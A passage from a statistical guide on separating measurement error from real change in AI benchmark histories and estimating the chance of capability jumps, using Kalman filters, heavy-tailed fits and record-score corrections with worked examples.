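| 20 gains, error variance known, each score the average of four runs | 0.0043 |
| 20 gains, no measurement error | 0.0032 |
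| 80 gains, error variance unknown | 0.0037 |

Knowing the error variance helps less than reducing it. Even with exact scores, the estimate would have a standard error of about a third of the true value, because 20 gains are a small sample of real progress. The forecaster should include this uncertainty when calculating the chance of a jump, instead of using a single value of $t$.

When the error in each score is known, the filter can also give noisier scores less weight. Near 95%, the error in a score from the invented benchmark is 0.23 log-odds instead of 0.10. The Kalman gain for the first such score falls from 0.62 to 0.23, so the filter treats most of any difference between the observed and predicted scores as noise.

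### Unequal gaps and different labs

Releases rarely arrive at equal intervals, so the usual adjustment is to make the variance of real change proportional to the time between observations. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models* (2016) describes this for a random walk without drift. With drift, real change over a gap of $\Delta_k$ quarters has mean $\mu\Delta_k$ and variance $t^2\Delta_k$. For the invented developer, the Kalman gain would be 0.44 after a gap of 16 days and 0.72 after six months.

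This adjustment assumes that capability accumulates steadily between releases. If each release adds its own unpredictable change, perhaps because it comes from a new training run, part of the variance doesn't depend on the time between releases. A forecaster can't separate the two parts using a short history, and so should try both assumptions.

Epoch AI's data on the first reasoning models to set ECI records show the effect of unequal gaps. The table compares each gain with the fitted rate of 14 points a year. The standard errors are calculated from the published 90% intervals, assuming that the errors in different scores are independent.

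| New record | Days since previous record | Expected gain | Recorded gain | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 96 | 3.7 | 6.0 | +2.3 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 16 | 0.6 | 2.4 | +1.8 | 1.7 |

The gain for o3 is four times the expected size but only about one standard error above it. The differences also alternate in sign, as they would if measurement error caused them, but three gains are too few to be strong evidence.

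Gemini 2.5 Pro may instead have been less advanced for its date than OpenAI's models, which would produce one small gain followed by one large gain without any error. From o1 to o3, OpenAI gained 4.4 points in 120 days, close to the expected 4.6.

Successive gains can be strongly negatively correlated even without measurement error. Suppose two labs take turns releasing a model each quarter and both improve by exactly 0.30 a quarter, but one is always 0.20 behind. The recorded gains from one release to the next alternate between 0.10 and 0.50, so their lag-one correlation is −1. Independent measurement error cannot push the correlation below −0.5, so a value far below that in a long history points to another cause.

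A better model gives each lab its own capability path, with a shared drift and correlated random changes, because labs learn from each other. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) describes a similar model for students who take tests at irregular times, with separate effects for the day and the test. For AI, labs would replace students and test protocols would replace days. Estimating the extra parameters requires more data, so a forecaster with one short history is usually better off comparing successive models from the same lab.

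The filter should also receive every main release, including those that set no record. A score enters a record series only if it beats all earlier scores, which makes lucky scores more likely to enter than unlucky ones. The errors in such a series therefore don't average zero, although the filter assumes they do.

### Errors that persist

Some errors last for several releases, for example because a lab keeps using the same favourable scaffold. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors in successive scores, and suppose it decays geometrically as the gap between scores grows. Errors then add $2s^2(1-\rho)$ to the variance of recorded gains and $-s^2(1-\rho)^2$ to their lag-one covariance. The table shows what the simple formulas would give for the invented developer.

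| Correlation between successive errors | Standard deviation of recorded gains | Lag-one correlation | Estimated $t$ (true value 0.10) | Estimated $s$ (true value 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Persistent errors largely cancel out of the gains, but the formulas count most of the remaining error as real change. Reruns under the same protocol don't reveal these errors either.

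An error that begins or ends during the history does more damage. If a new scaffold adds 0.38 log-odds to every later score, the filter cannot distinguish the step from a real gain. The forecaster should add an unknown offset to the scores after the change and base its starting estimate and standard error on models tested under both the old and new protocols.

A shared error can also grow with capability. METR (2026) removed a penalty on steep curves from its fit. The penalty had lengthened recent models' time horizons more than those of earlier models, so part of the recorded growth came from the method. No analysis of the horizons' ups and downs would have shown this, because the error rose gradually with capability.

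Comparing two independent testing programmes can reveal such errors. If both test the same releases on a common scale and their errors are unrelated, the covariance between their recorded gains estimates $t^2$ directly. Errors that persist within one programme don't bias this estimate. But the public record offers few such comparisons. In an audit of 71 quantitative results used to track AI progress, Costa found that 52 came from METR, a concentration equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources.

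### Keeping real jumps in the estimates

A model with normal shocks treats very large gains as almost impossible, so it smooths them out. Suppose the invented developer makes one real gain of 0.80 among many gains of exactly 0.30, and every score is free of error. A smoother that assumes $t=s=0.10$ estimates the large gain at only 0.52 and the gains just before and after it at 0.39, so a forecaster who counted smoothed gains of at least 0.80 would find none.

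Heavy-tailed shocks solve this problem by making large gains rare instead of nearly impossible. The shocks can follow a Student-t distribution or a mixture, in which most gains come from a narrow normal curve and a few from a wide one. Suppose that 98% of the developer's gains come from a curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 and 2% from one with a standard deviation of 0.50, both centered on the average of 0.30. After the surprise of 0.50 in the earlier update, the probability that the gain came from the wide curve rises from 2% to 32%. It then rises to 47% if the next model scores 1.10, or falls to about 6% if that model scores 0.60.

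The result depends heavily on the assumed share of exceptional gains. If that share were 0.5% instead of 2%, the probability after a confirming score would be 18%, and if it were 10%, the probability would be 82%. But this share is what the forecaster wants to know, and a single history with one candidate jump can't determine it. The forecaster has to estimate it from many histories or openly state an assumption.

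Measurement errors can have heavy tails too, since a bug or server fault can ruin an otherwise precise test. If both real gains and errors can be extreme, it is hard to tell from one surprising score which occurred. A rerun can settle the question immediately if the error was specific to that run. Otherwise, the forecaster has to wait for the next release.

### A comparison with technology costs

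Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied a related model to the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. The logarithm of cost followed a random walk with drift, and each year's shock could carry over into the next:

$$y_k-y_{k-1}=\mu+v_k+\theta v_{k-1}$$

Here $v_k$ is the new shock and $\theta$ is the share that carries over. The lag-one correlation is $\theta/(1+\theta^2)$. A random walk observed with independent error produces gains of the same form, but with a negative $\theta$. For the invented developer, $\theta$ is −0.38.

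Farmer and Lafond found positive values of $\theta$ and firmly rejected a value of zero. They tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past data, each based on the five most recent yearly changes. A $\theta$ of 0.63 best matched the size of the forecast errors, while a weighted average of the estimates for individual technologies gave 0.25.

The sign matters for long forecasts. The table assumes that recorded gains have a standard deviation of 0.173 in every case, that the drift is known and that the forecast starts from the latest score.

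| $\theta$ | Lag-one correlation | Standard deviation of forecast error eight releases ahead |
|---|---|---|
| −0.38 (invented developer) | −0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0 (independent gains) | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 (Farmer and Lafond, weighted average) | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 0.63 (Farmer and Lafond, best match) | 0.45 | 0.66 |

Measurement errors cancel out over time, but shocks that carry over from one period to the next add up. A forecaster who borrowed the value 0.63 for the invented developer would make the forecast about twice as uncertain as it should be.

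Part of the positive correlation may arise because many of the recorded costs were yearly averages. Averaging a random walk over successive years produces a lag-one correlation of about 0.25, which corresponds to a $\theta$ of 0.27. That is close to the average across individual technologies, but it does not explain the higher value of 0.63. AI benchmark scores are usually single measurements, so they don't have this source of positive correlation.

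Farmer and Lafond's method for handling short histories is more useful for AI than their value of $\theta$. Many of their series had only 15 or 20 points, too few to estimate $\theta$ reliably for each technology, so they used one value for all 53. A forecaster could similarly share parameters across labs or benchmarks. Sharing one value of $t$ is riskier, because the costs of technologies that improved faster also changed less steadily. A value of $t$ estimated from a slow period of AI progress may therefore be too small for a fast one.

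Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails. This is mildly reassuring, but yearly cost averages would smooth out sudden changes that would appear in a series of individual model releases.

A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), extended the method to costs that fall with cumulative production instead of time. The closest equivalent for AI would link gains to training compute. Public data are too sparse for this, because Costa found both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven of 62 systems.

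### Curves fitted to AI data

No published study appears to have fitted a state-space model, with separate variances for real change and measurement error, to a history of AI benchmark scores. Most researchers fit curves instead. In its 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures using unweighted least squares, which gives imprecise scores as much influence as precise ones. On the measures that showed acceleration, several curves predicted later data about equally well.

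Two other studies contain parts of a state-space model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates hidden capabilities from noisy scores, but it estimates the rate of progress afterwards and does not model how capability changes from one release to the next. *The Price of Intelligence* gives each model its own standard error and estimates the spread of true capability, both of which a filter would need.

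The closest published analysis is Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which estimates task difficulty, model ability and the trend together from METR's results. It treats each model's ability as a smooth curve over release dates plus a random departure. These departures do not accumulate, unlike the shocks in a random walk, so an exceptional model does not change the expected ability of the next one.

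Moss tried four curves for the logarithm of the time horizon: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. But the curves' forecasts for when the 50% horizon would reach two thresholds differed much more.

| Curve | One month, mean date (95% interval) | 125 years, mean date (95% interval) |
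|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months is just below that range, which is weak evidence for the curves that bend upwards, although METR had also changed its tasks. Moss warns that the analysis's intervals are too narrow because it treats human task times as exact.

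Later data can rule out a curve that once fitted well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at that point, and frontier horizons were then between one and four hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of at most about eight hours. Public models have since reached 27 hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve mainly to show how fragile such forecasts are. They also proposed that overall progress is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. Under that model, real gains would come in waves, which would produce the positive correlation that can hide measurement error.

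Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, extended Moss's model to account for errors in human task times. On the log scale, the deviations of individual times from a task's typical time had heavy tails, and a Student-t distribution fitted them much better than a normal distribution. He also tried a trend with one break, which fell in early 2024. The slope was more than seven times as steep after the break as before it. When he weighted the two trends to give the best combined predictions, the trend with a break received 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%, which he called "a lean, not a clear win".

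The choice of trend also affects the estimate of $t$, since a straight line fitted to accelerating progress exaggerates departures from the trend, while a more flexible curve can fit a real jump as part of the trend. A state-space model can let the drift change slowly, but this adds a third variance to estimate from the same few releases. With a history as short as METR's, it is safer to repeat the analysis with constant and changing drift and report how much the estimate of $t$ depends on that choice.

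## Fitting the distribution of jump sizes

After separating measurement error from real change, the forecaster can turn the spread of real gains into the chance of a jump. The invented developer's gains average 0.30 log-odds, so a gain of 0.80 lies 0.50 above the average. If gains follow a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a given release reaches 0.80 is

$$P=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.50}{\sigma}\right)$$

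where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The recorded gains have a standard deviation of 0.173, which gives a chance of about 0.0019. The true gains have a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives about 3 in 10 million. A forecaster who leaves the measurement error in therefore overstates the chance almost 7,000 times.

| Standard deviation used | Standard deviations from the average to 0.80 | Chance per release |
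|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 6.2 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.10 (true gains) | 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.12 | 4.2 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 0.141 (error variance halved by Wang's rule) | 3.5 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 0.173 (recorded gains) | 2.9 | 1 in 500 |

The chance is so sensitive to the standard deviation because the height of a normal curve falls as $e^{-z^2/2}$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. When $z$ is well above 1, a 1% rise in the standard deviation raises the chance by about $z^2+1$ percent. At $z=5$, a 1% rise therefore raises the chance by about 26%, and a 10% rise multiplies it almost tenfold.

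A short history can't give the spread that precisely. With 20 gains and a known error variance, the estimated variance of real gains is 0.010, with a standard error of about 0.006. Raising that estimate by one standard error makes the chance about 1 in 25,000, and lowering it by one standard error makes the chance less than one in a trillion.

### Allowing for the unknown spread and shape

The usual remedy for an uncertain spread is to replace the normal curve with a Student-t. Farmer and Lafond derive the formula for a random walk with normal shocks. If the forecaster estimates the drift and the standard deviation $\hat K$ from the last $m$ gains, the error of a forecast $\tau$ steps ahead follows

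$$\frac{\text{forecast error}}{\hat K\sqrt{\tau+\tau^2/m}}\sim t_{m-1}$$

where $t_{m-1}$ is a Student-t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. If the invented developer's scores were free of error and 20 gains gave an estimate of exactly 0.10, the chance of a gain 0.50 above the estimated average would be about 1 in 19,000. With only five gains it would be about 1 in 190. The real gains are normal in both cases, and the extra probability comes entirely from not knowing their spread.

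The formula still assumes that the shocks are normal, and 20 gains are too few to test this. The table compares four distribution shapes, each with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Shape of the real gains | Gains more than 0.20 from the average, expected in 20 releases | Chance of a gain of at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Laplace (two exponential curves back to back) | 1.2 | 1 in 2,400 |
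| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.0 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.8 | 1 in 620 |

All four shapes predict about one fairly unusual gain in 20 releases, so the history looks much the same under each, but their estimates for a jump differ by a factor of more than 5,000. The shape matters most for the next release. When Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with Student-t shocks, the heavy tails increased forecast errors mainly at short horizons.

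Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for combining a calculated probability with doubts about the calculation. If $X$ is the event and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million.

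If the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the invented developer's real gains follow the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, the chance of a jump is about 1 in 6,000, nearly all of it from the Student-t case. Ord and colleagues also suggest, based on dosing errors in hospitals, that people make about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. That error rate alone makes "3 in 10 million" too small to publish as a forecast.

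### False fat tails from unequal error

A history can look heavy-tailed even if every gain and every error is normal. Suppose a forecaster pools equal numbers of gains from two 400-question benchmarks, one where the developer's models score near 50% and one where they score near 98%. Real gains in log-odds have a variance of 0.01 on both. Measurement error adds 0.02 on the first benchmark but about 0.255 on the second, because error in log-odds grows as scores approach 100%. The recorded gains therefore have variances of 0.03 and 0.265.

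Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of their variance, and it equals 3 for a normal curve. For a mixture of normal curves with the same mean and different variances $v$,

$$\text{kurtosis}=3\times\frac{\text{average of }v^2}{(\text{average of }v)^2}=3\times\frac{0.0356}{0.1475^2}\approx4.9$$

A forecaster who chose a Student-t to match this kurtosis would use about seven degrees of freedom and conclude that jumps are part of the process. About 8% of the pooled gains would be 0.80 or more, almost all of them from the second benchmark. Real errors near a ceiling are lopsided, which makes the tails even heavier. A model that is expected to miss 8 of 400 questions gains 0.70 log-odds if it misses only 4, but loses 0.42 if it misses 12.

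ECI scores also have unequal errors. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, so Claude Fable 5's score has about five times the error variance. Recent scores may share much of their error, and shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from another to get the gain, but a forecaster needs the resampled fits to find out how much cancels.

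The remedy is to give each gain its own error variance $v_i$ and fit

$$g_i\sim N(\mu,\;t^2+v_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the recorded gain, $\mu$ the average gain and $t^2$ the variance of real gains. The fit then gives noisy gains little weight. In this example, a gain near the ceiling carries about 1/78 as much information about $t^2$ as one near 50%.

To check whether unequal error caused the fat tail, the forecaster can divide each deviation from $\mu$ by its own standard deviation, $\sqrt{t^2+v_i}$. If it did, the kurtosis of the rescaled deviations should be near 3. The check is weak for a short history, because the kurtosis of 20 normal values has a standard error of about 1.

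### Treatments that hide large gains

Other common ways of preparing the data make the tail too thin. The table starts from the developer's true gains and shows what a normal fit would give after each treatment.

| Treatment | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of a gain of at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 in 10 million |
| Discard gains more than two standard deviations from the average | 0.30 | 0.088 | 7 in a billion |
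| Use smoothed estimates of the gains | 0.30 | 0.07 | under 1 in a trillion |
| Discard gains above 0.35 because the score reached the ceiling | 0.25 | 0.07 | under 1 in 100 trillion |
| Divide yearly gains by four | 0.30 | 0.05 | under 1 in a billion trillion |

A ceiling does the most damage when the forecaster drops the affected gains, because large gains are the likeliest to reach it. The better treatment is to count such a gain as censored, meaning that only a lower limit is known. If $f$ is the density of recorded gains and $F$ its cumulative distribution, the likelihood is

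$$\prod_{\text{measured}} f(g_i)\;\times\prod_{\text{censored}}\left[1-F(c_i)\right]$$

where $c_i$ is the lower limit for gain $i$. A gain known only to exceed 0.35 then counts as evidence for every larger value in proportion to its probability.

Discarding outliers is harder to judge, because a bad measurement and a real jump can look the same. *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (2018) warns that a few corrupted values at the top of a sample can severely bias an estimate of the tail, and proposes trimming them. *Robust Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring via Minimum Density Power Divergence* (2025) found that standard estimators for censored data perform much worse when some of the extremes are contaminated, and that a robust estimator had much smaller errors overall.

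Both methods suit samples with many extreme values, but in a history of 20 gains with one candidate jump, trimming that jump changes the observed jump rate from 5% to zero. The forecaster should therefore remove a gain, however large, only when there is evidence of measurement error, such as a bug or a failed rerun.

### Thin and heavy tails under the same error

Measurement error affects thin-tailed and heavy-tailed gains very differently. In the table, real gains have a standard deviation of 0.10, and normal error adds a variance of 0.02. The heavy-tailed gains follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

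| Gain above the average | Normal gains: true chance | Normal gains: recorded chance | Heavy-tailed gains: true chance | Heavy-tailed gains: recorded chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 280 |
| 1.00 | about $10^{-23}$ | 1 in 260 million | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 4,200 |

If real gains are normally distributed, measurement error creates nearly all the apparent jumps. If they are heavy-tailed, error about doubles the number of gains at 0.50 above the average but adds only about 14% at 1.00. In that case, a very large recorded gain is probably real, because normally distributed errors of that size are much rarer than real gains of that size.

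Statistical theory gives a similar result. A review in *Shape without scale* (2026) describes proofs that estimates of a heavy tail survive imprecise data when the errors are negligible compared with the extreme values themselves. The standard tool is the Hill estimator, which *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation* (2023) studies for values observed with error. It uses the $k$ largest of $n$ positive values:

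$$\hat\gamma=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}$$

Here $X_{(1)}$ is the largest value, $X_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. The chance of exceeding a large value $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-1/\gamma}$.

The Hill estimate of $\gamma$ has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt k$. With 20 gains, a forecaster might treat the top four as the tail, which gives an error of 50%. If the estimate were 1/3, the plausible range would be 1/6 to 1/2. A jump twice as large would then be anywhere from 4 to 64 times rarer. The estimator also assumes a heavy tail, and it gives a positive $\gamma$ even for normal data.

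### What deconvolution can recover

Deconvolution tries to recover the whole distribution of real gains from the recorded gains and the known distribution of the errors. It treats a distribution as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe its overall width, and fast waves describe details, such as a separate cluster of jumps. Error shrinks each wave by a known factor, so the method divides by that factor:

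$$\varphi_{\text{real}}(u)=\frac{\varphi_{\text{recorded}}(u)}{\varphi_{\text{error}}(u)},\qquad \varphi_{\text{error}}(u)=e^{-vu^2/2}$$

where $\varphi(u)$, the characteristic function, gives the size of the wave with frequency $u$, and $v$ is the variance of normal error in a gain. Division restores the wave but also magnifies the sampling noise. The table gives rough figures for 20 gains with $v=0.02$, treating the gains as independent.

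| Frequency $u$ | True size of the wave | Share left after error | Sampling noise after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 12 |

At a frequency of 20, the noise is about 90 times the size of the wave. Reducing it to the size of the wave would take about 160,000 gains.

Adding more releases improves the estimate very slowly. *Adaptive Posterior Convergence Rates in Bayesian Density Deconvolution with Supersmooth Errors* (2013) gives the best possible convergence rate for measurement errors of this kind as $(\log n)^{-\eta/\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of gains, $\eta$ is the smoothness of the true distribution and $\beta$ is the smoothness of the error distribution. If $\eta$ and $\beta$ are both 2, going from 20 gains to 400 would only halve the estimation error.

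Deconvolution can still work when the errors are small. *Asymptotic normality of the deconvolution kernel density estimator* (2008) cites calculations in which it performed well at reasonable sample sizes when the error variance was low compared with the variance of the true values. For the invented developer, the error variance is 200% of the true variance. Averaging ten runs of every model would cut that to 20%.

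Reruns also reveal the error distribution, because the difference between two runs of the same model contains only error. *Density deconvolution from repeated measurements without symmetry assumption on the errors* (2014) develops a method for such data that works even when the errors are asymmetric.

With a few dozen releases, a forecaster can estimate the average gain and, roughly, the spread of real gains. A gain much larger than measurement error would explain may also show that jumps can happen. But the shape of the tail has to come from an assumption or from other histories, so it is better to choose a few plausible shapes, add the known errors to each, and compare how well they fit the recorded scores.

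### Series that keep only record scores

Keeping only the scores that beat all earlier ones changes the distribution before any fitting begins. Even a developer that makes no progress will set records by luck. *Records in a changing world* explains that if scores are independent draws from one distribution, the $n$th score has a $1/n$ chance of being a record. In a history of 20 such scores, we should expect about 2.6 apparent improvements after the first score.

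A lucky record also makes the next gain look smaller. If a record score is 0.20 too high and the next model is really 0.30 better, measured without error, the record rises by only 0.10. Unlucky scores drop out of the series, so the next record combines the gains of several releases.

These effects are small for the invented developer, since only about 4% of its quarterly releases fail to beat the previous score. They are larger when releases are more frequent. Suppose the developer replaces each release with ten smaller ones, each with a real gain of exactly 0.03, and each score still has an error of 0.10. About 37% of the smaller releases would set a record, and the average step between records would be 0.08, nearly three times the real gain per release.

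*Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error* (Edery, Kostinski and colleagues, 2013) studied random walks with no upward drift. Adding noise to each reading increased the number of records, while requiring a new record to beat the old maximum by a minimum margin reduced the number. With exponentially distributed steps, a margin equal to the average step length removed 63% of the records. As the margin grew, the number of records fell fastest for normally distributed steps and slowest for very heavy-tailed ones.

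These figures don't carry over directly to AI, where scores have a strong upward trend. A lucky score on a leaderboard also becomes the new maximum to beat, which never happened in the noise simulations. A minimum margin is still a useful check. Epoch AI's 13 reasoning-model records include GPT-5 Pro, which beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points although its 90% interval is 3.6 points wide. With a minimum margin of one point, the number of gains falls from 12 to 9 and the median gain rises from 2.2 points to 2.4. The largest gain, from o1-mini to o1, is then 2.5 times the median instead of 2.8.

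In the same data, steps were smaller when records came more often. The record rose at about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, but the average step fell from 2.7 points to 1.8 because records came about every six weeks instead of every nine. A distribution fitted to the earlier steps would overstate the later ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the frequency of releases also affects public impressions. Many more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which may be why people's sense of the two jumps did not match the estimated capabilities.

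Leaderboards that accept many resubmissions are an extreme case. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which tracks record scores for eight developers, sets apart leaderboards where model variants and resubmissions arrive orders of magnitude more often than flagship releases.

Fitting every main release, as recommended for the Kalman filter, also uses far more data than fitting only the record-setting ones. Of the roughly 90 models in Epoch AI's data that were released between March 2025 and early June 2026, only 11 set a record.

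### The estimate of one in fifty

The estimate by Erdil and Sevilla that tenfold-larger gains come about once in 50 improvements rests entirely on record scores. The longest series on a single benchmark had only 13 improvements, so they used a random-effects model. It estimates the spread of the residuals from all benchmarks together, but gives each benchmark $c$ its own intercept in the equation for shrinking gains:

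$$\alpha_c\sim N(-1.55,\;0.20)$$

The second number in the brackets is a variance. Erdil and Sevilla also tried letting the slope $\beta$ vary between benchmarks, but this did not improve the predictions. To test the model, they left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the rest. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. A version in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 10.8%.

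The figure of one in 50 depends on what "the recent past" means. The residuals in this fit have a standard deviation of 1.08, so a gain ten times the fitted typical gain should occur about once in 60 improvements. A gain ten times the previous gain should occur more often, about once in 15, because the previous gain may have been unusually small.

Several artifacts probably push the estimate up. The typical fifth improvement on a benchmark was about 0.085 log-odds. For scores near 50%, the standard error of a gain is 0.14 log-odds on a 400-question test, so luck could easily outweigh the real improvement, but only about 0.03 on a 10,000-question test. Tiny lucky records affect the fit more than their size suggests because the model uses the logarithm of the gain. A rise from 90.0% to 90.1% is only 0.011 log-odds, which on the logarithmic scale is nearly two standard deviations below the typical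 fifth gain. Such records widen the fitted curve on both sides, which also raises the estimated chance of very large gains. Changes in test set-up and all-or-nothing scoring can add large false gains.

Other artifacts lower the estimate. Faulty questions make late gains look smaller, and frequent publication splits one advance into several small records. The data don't show which effects are larger. The good match to a normal curve doesn't settle this, because a mixture of real gains and errors could match it as well.

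Luck alone cannot explain the records. If each record were just the best result so far in a steady stream of draws from one distribution, the time between records would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each new one. Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps stayed constant or grew slowly, both on AI benchmarks and in speedrunning, where people compete to finish video games quickly. Their model leaves out lasting changes in the rate of progress. They saw such changes in only a few speedrunning series, which was not enough to test a model of them.

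Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* calls the evidence tentative, and that evidence covers an earlier period. The estimate also counts improvements on one benchmark, while a modern release can raise scores on dozens at once. Applying its spread to another history can give badly wrong results. If the invented developer's gains had a median of 0.30 and this spread on the logarithmic scale, nearly one release in five would gain at least 0.80.

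### An order of work

1. Define the jump before looking at the gains. State its size, the scale and whether the forecast is per release or per year.
2. List every main release with its date, number of questions and test conditions. Rerun models or estimate an offset where the conditions changed.
3. Convert scores to a scale suited to the scoring rule, and mark scores at a ceiling or floor as censored.
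4. Give each score its own error variance, using reruns or question-level results where they exist.
5. Fit the trend, the real gains and the errors together. Because neighbouring gains share a score, fit the scores instead of treating the gains as independent.
6. Repeat the fit with a normal curve and at least one heavy-tailed shape.
7. Average the chance of a jump over the plausible values of the spread, instead of using only the best estimate.
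8. Test the method by forecasting later releases from earlier ones. Farmer and Lafond note that intervals based on a model's residuals are usually too narrow.

The table shows these steps applied to 20 of the invented developer's recorded gains, assuming the estimated average and variances are exactly right.

| Method | Chance of a gain of at least 0.80 |
|---|---|
| Normal curve, recorded spread | 1 in 500 |
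| Normal curve, corrected spread treated as exact | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Normal curve, averaged over uncertainty in the corrected spread | about 1 in 12,000 |
| Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, corrected spread treated as exact | 1 in 620 |

The third figure is based on the assumption that the uncertainty about the variance follows a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. The second figure is the true one, but only someone who already knew the spread and the shape could justify it. These 20 gains support only a range, from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 12,000, and most of the difference comes from the assumed shape.

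A published estimate should include:

- the definition of a jump, and the number of gains and candidate jumps in the history
- the spread of the gains before and after the correction for error, with the uncertainty in each
- the source of the error variances, and whether they differ between scores
- the chance of a jump under each shape and scale tried, including the uncorrected estimate
- every score removed, censored or adjusted, with the reason
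- whether the series includes releases that set no record, and how often releases came
- the results of forecasting past releases, including any jumps that the method missed

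## Checking whether an observed jump or speed-up is real

A fitted distribution gives the chance of a jump before it happens, but after a surprising score the forecaster still has to decide whether capability really jumped. An apparent speed-up, a lasting rise in the average gain per year, needs the same check, because a few lucky scores or a stretched scale can make a trend line steeper even if capability isn't improving faster.

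### The order of checks

The first step is to run the old and new models again, side by side, under one protocol. Only the new runs should count, because a score that was noticed for being high probably contains some luck. For example, the invented developer's latest model might record a gain of 0.80 log-odds, when the Kalman filter's best estimate of such a gain was 0.49. Ten new runs of each model would cut the standard error of the gain from 0.14 to about 0.045, easily enough to tell 0.49 from 0.80. Reruns do not reveal faulty questions or practice at the test task, because these affect every run alike.

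The next check is to rescore the same answers with partial credit or another continuous measure. If the jump shrinks to an ordinary gain, the scoring rule probably produced it.

If an index shows the jump, remove one benchmark at a time. Let $\hat g_{-b}$ be the gain without benchmark $b$, $\bar g$ the average of these gains and $B$ the number of benchmarks. The jackknife, a standard method for measuring how much an estimate depends on each piece of data, gives

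$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{B-1}{B}\sum_b(\hat g_{-b}-\bar g)^2}$$

In the earlier example of a release that gained 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.3 units on four benchmarks, leaving out each benchmark in turn gives average gains of 1.00, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.30. From these values, the standard error of the overall average gain of 0.80 is 0.50. Benchmarks that may share a flaw should also be left out together, because the others still affect the average when only one is removed.

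The next step is to look for a second measure with different flaws. Suppose each of two measures has a 38% chance of showing a speed-up that never happened. If their errors are independent, both will show one 14% of the time. If they share a flaw, that figure can be as high as 38%, in which case the second measure adds no evidence.

Finally, simulate how often the whole procedure raises a false alarm:

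1. Fit a history in which nothing unusual happens.
2. Generate artificial scores from it, with the real release dates, missing results and error variances.
3. Analyse each artificial history exactly like the real one, including any search for the date of a break.
4. Count how often the analysis reports a jump or speed-up.

The simulation comes last because it has to copy every choice made in the other checks. It should also copy how often the forecaster looks at the results. Suppose a forecaster knows that the invented developer's gains average 0.30 and raises an alarm whenever a recorded gain reaches 0.60. The chance of a false alarm is about 4% per release but about 57% over 20 releases. Requiring two successive gains to average at least 0.60 lowers the 20-release figure to under 3% but means waiting another quarter. Under either rule, a true doubling of the average gain has a 50% chance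 of triggering the alarm at the first opportunity.

### False alarms in simulated histories

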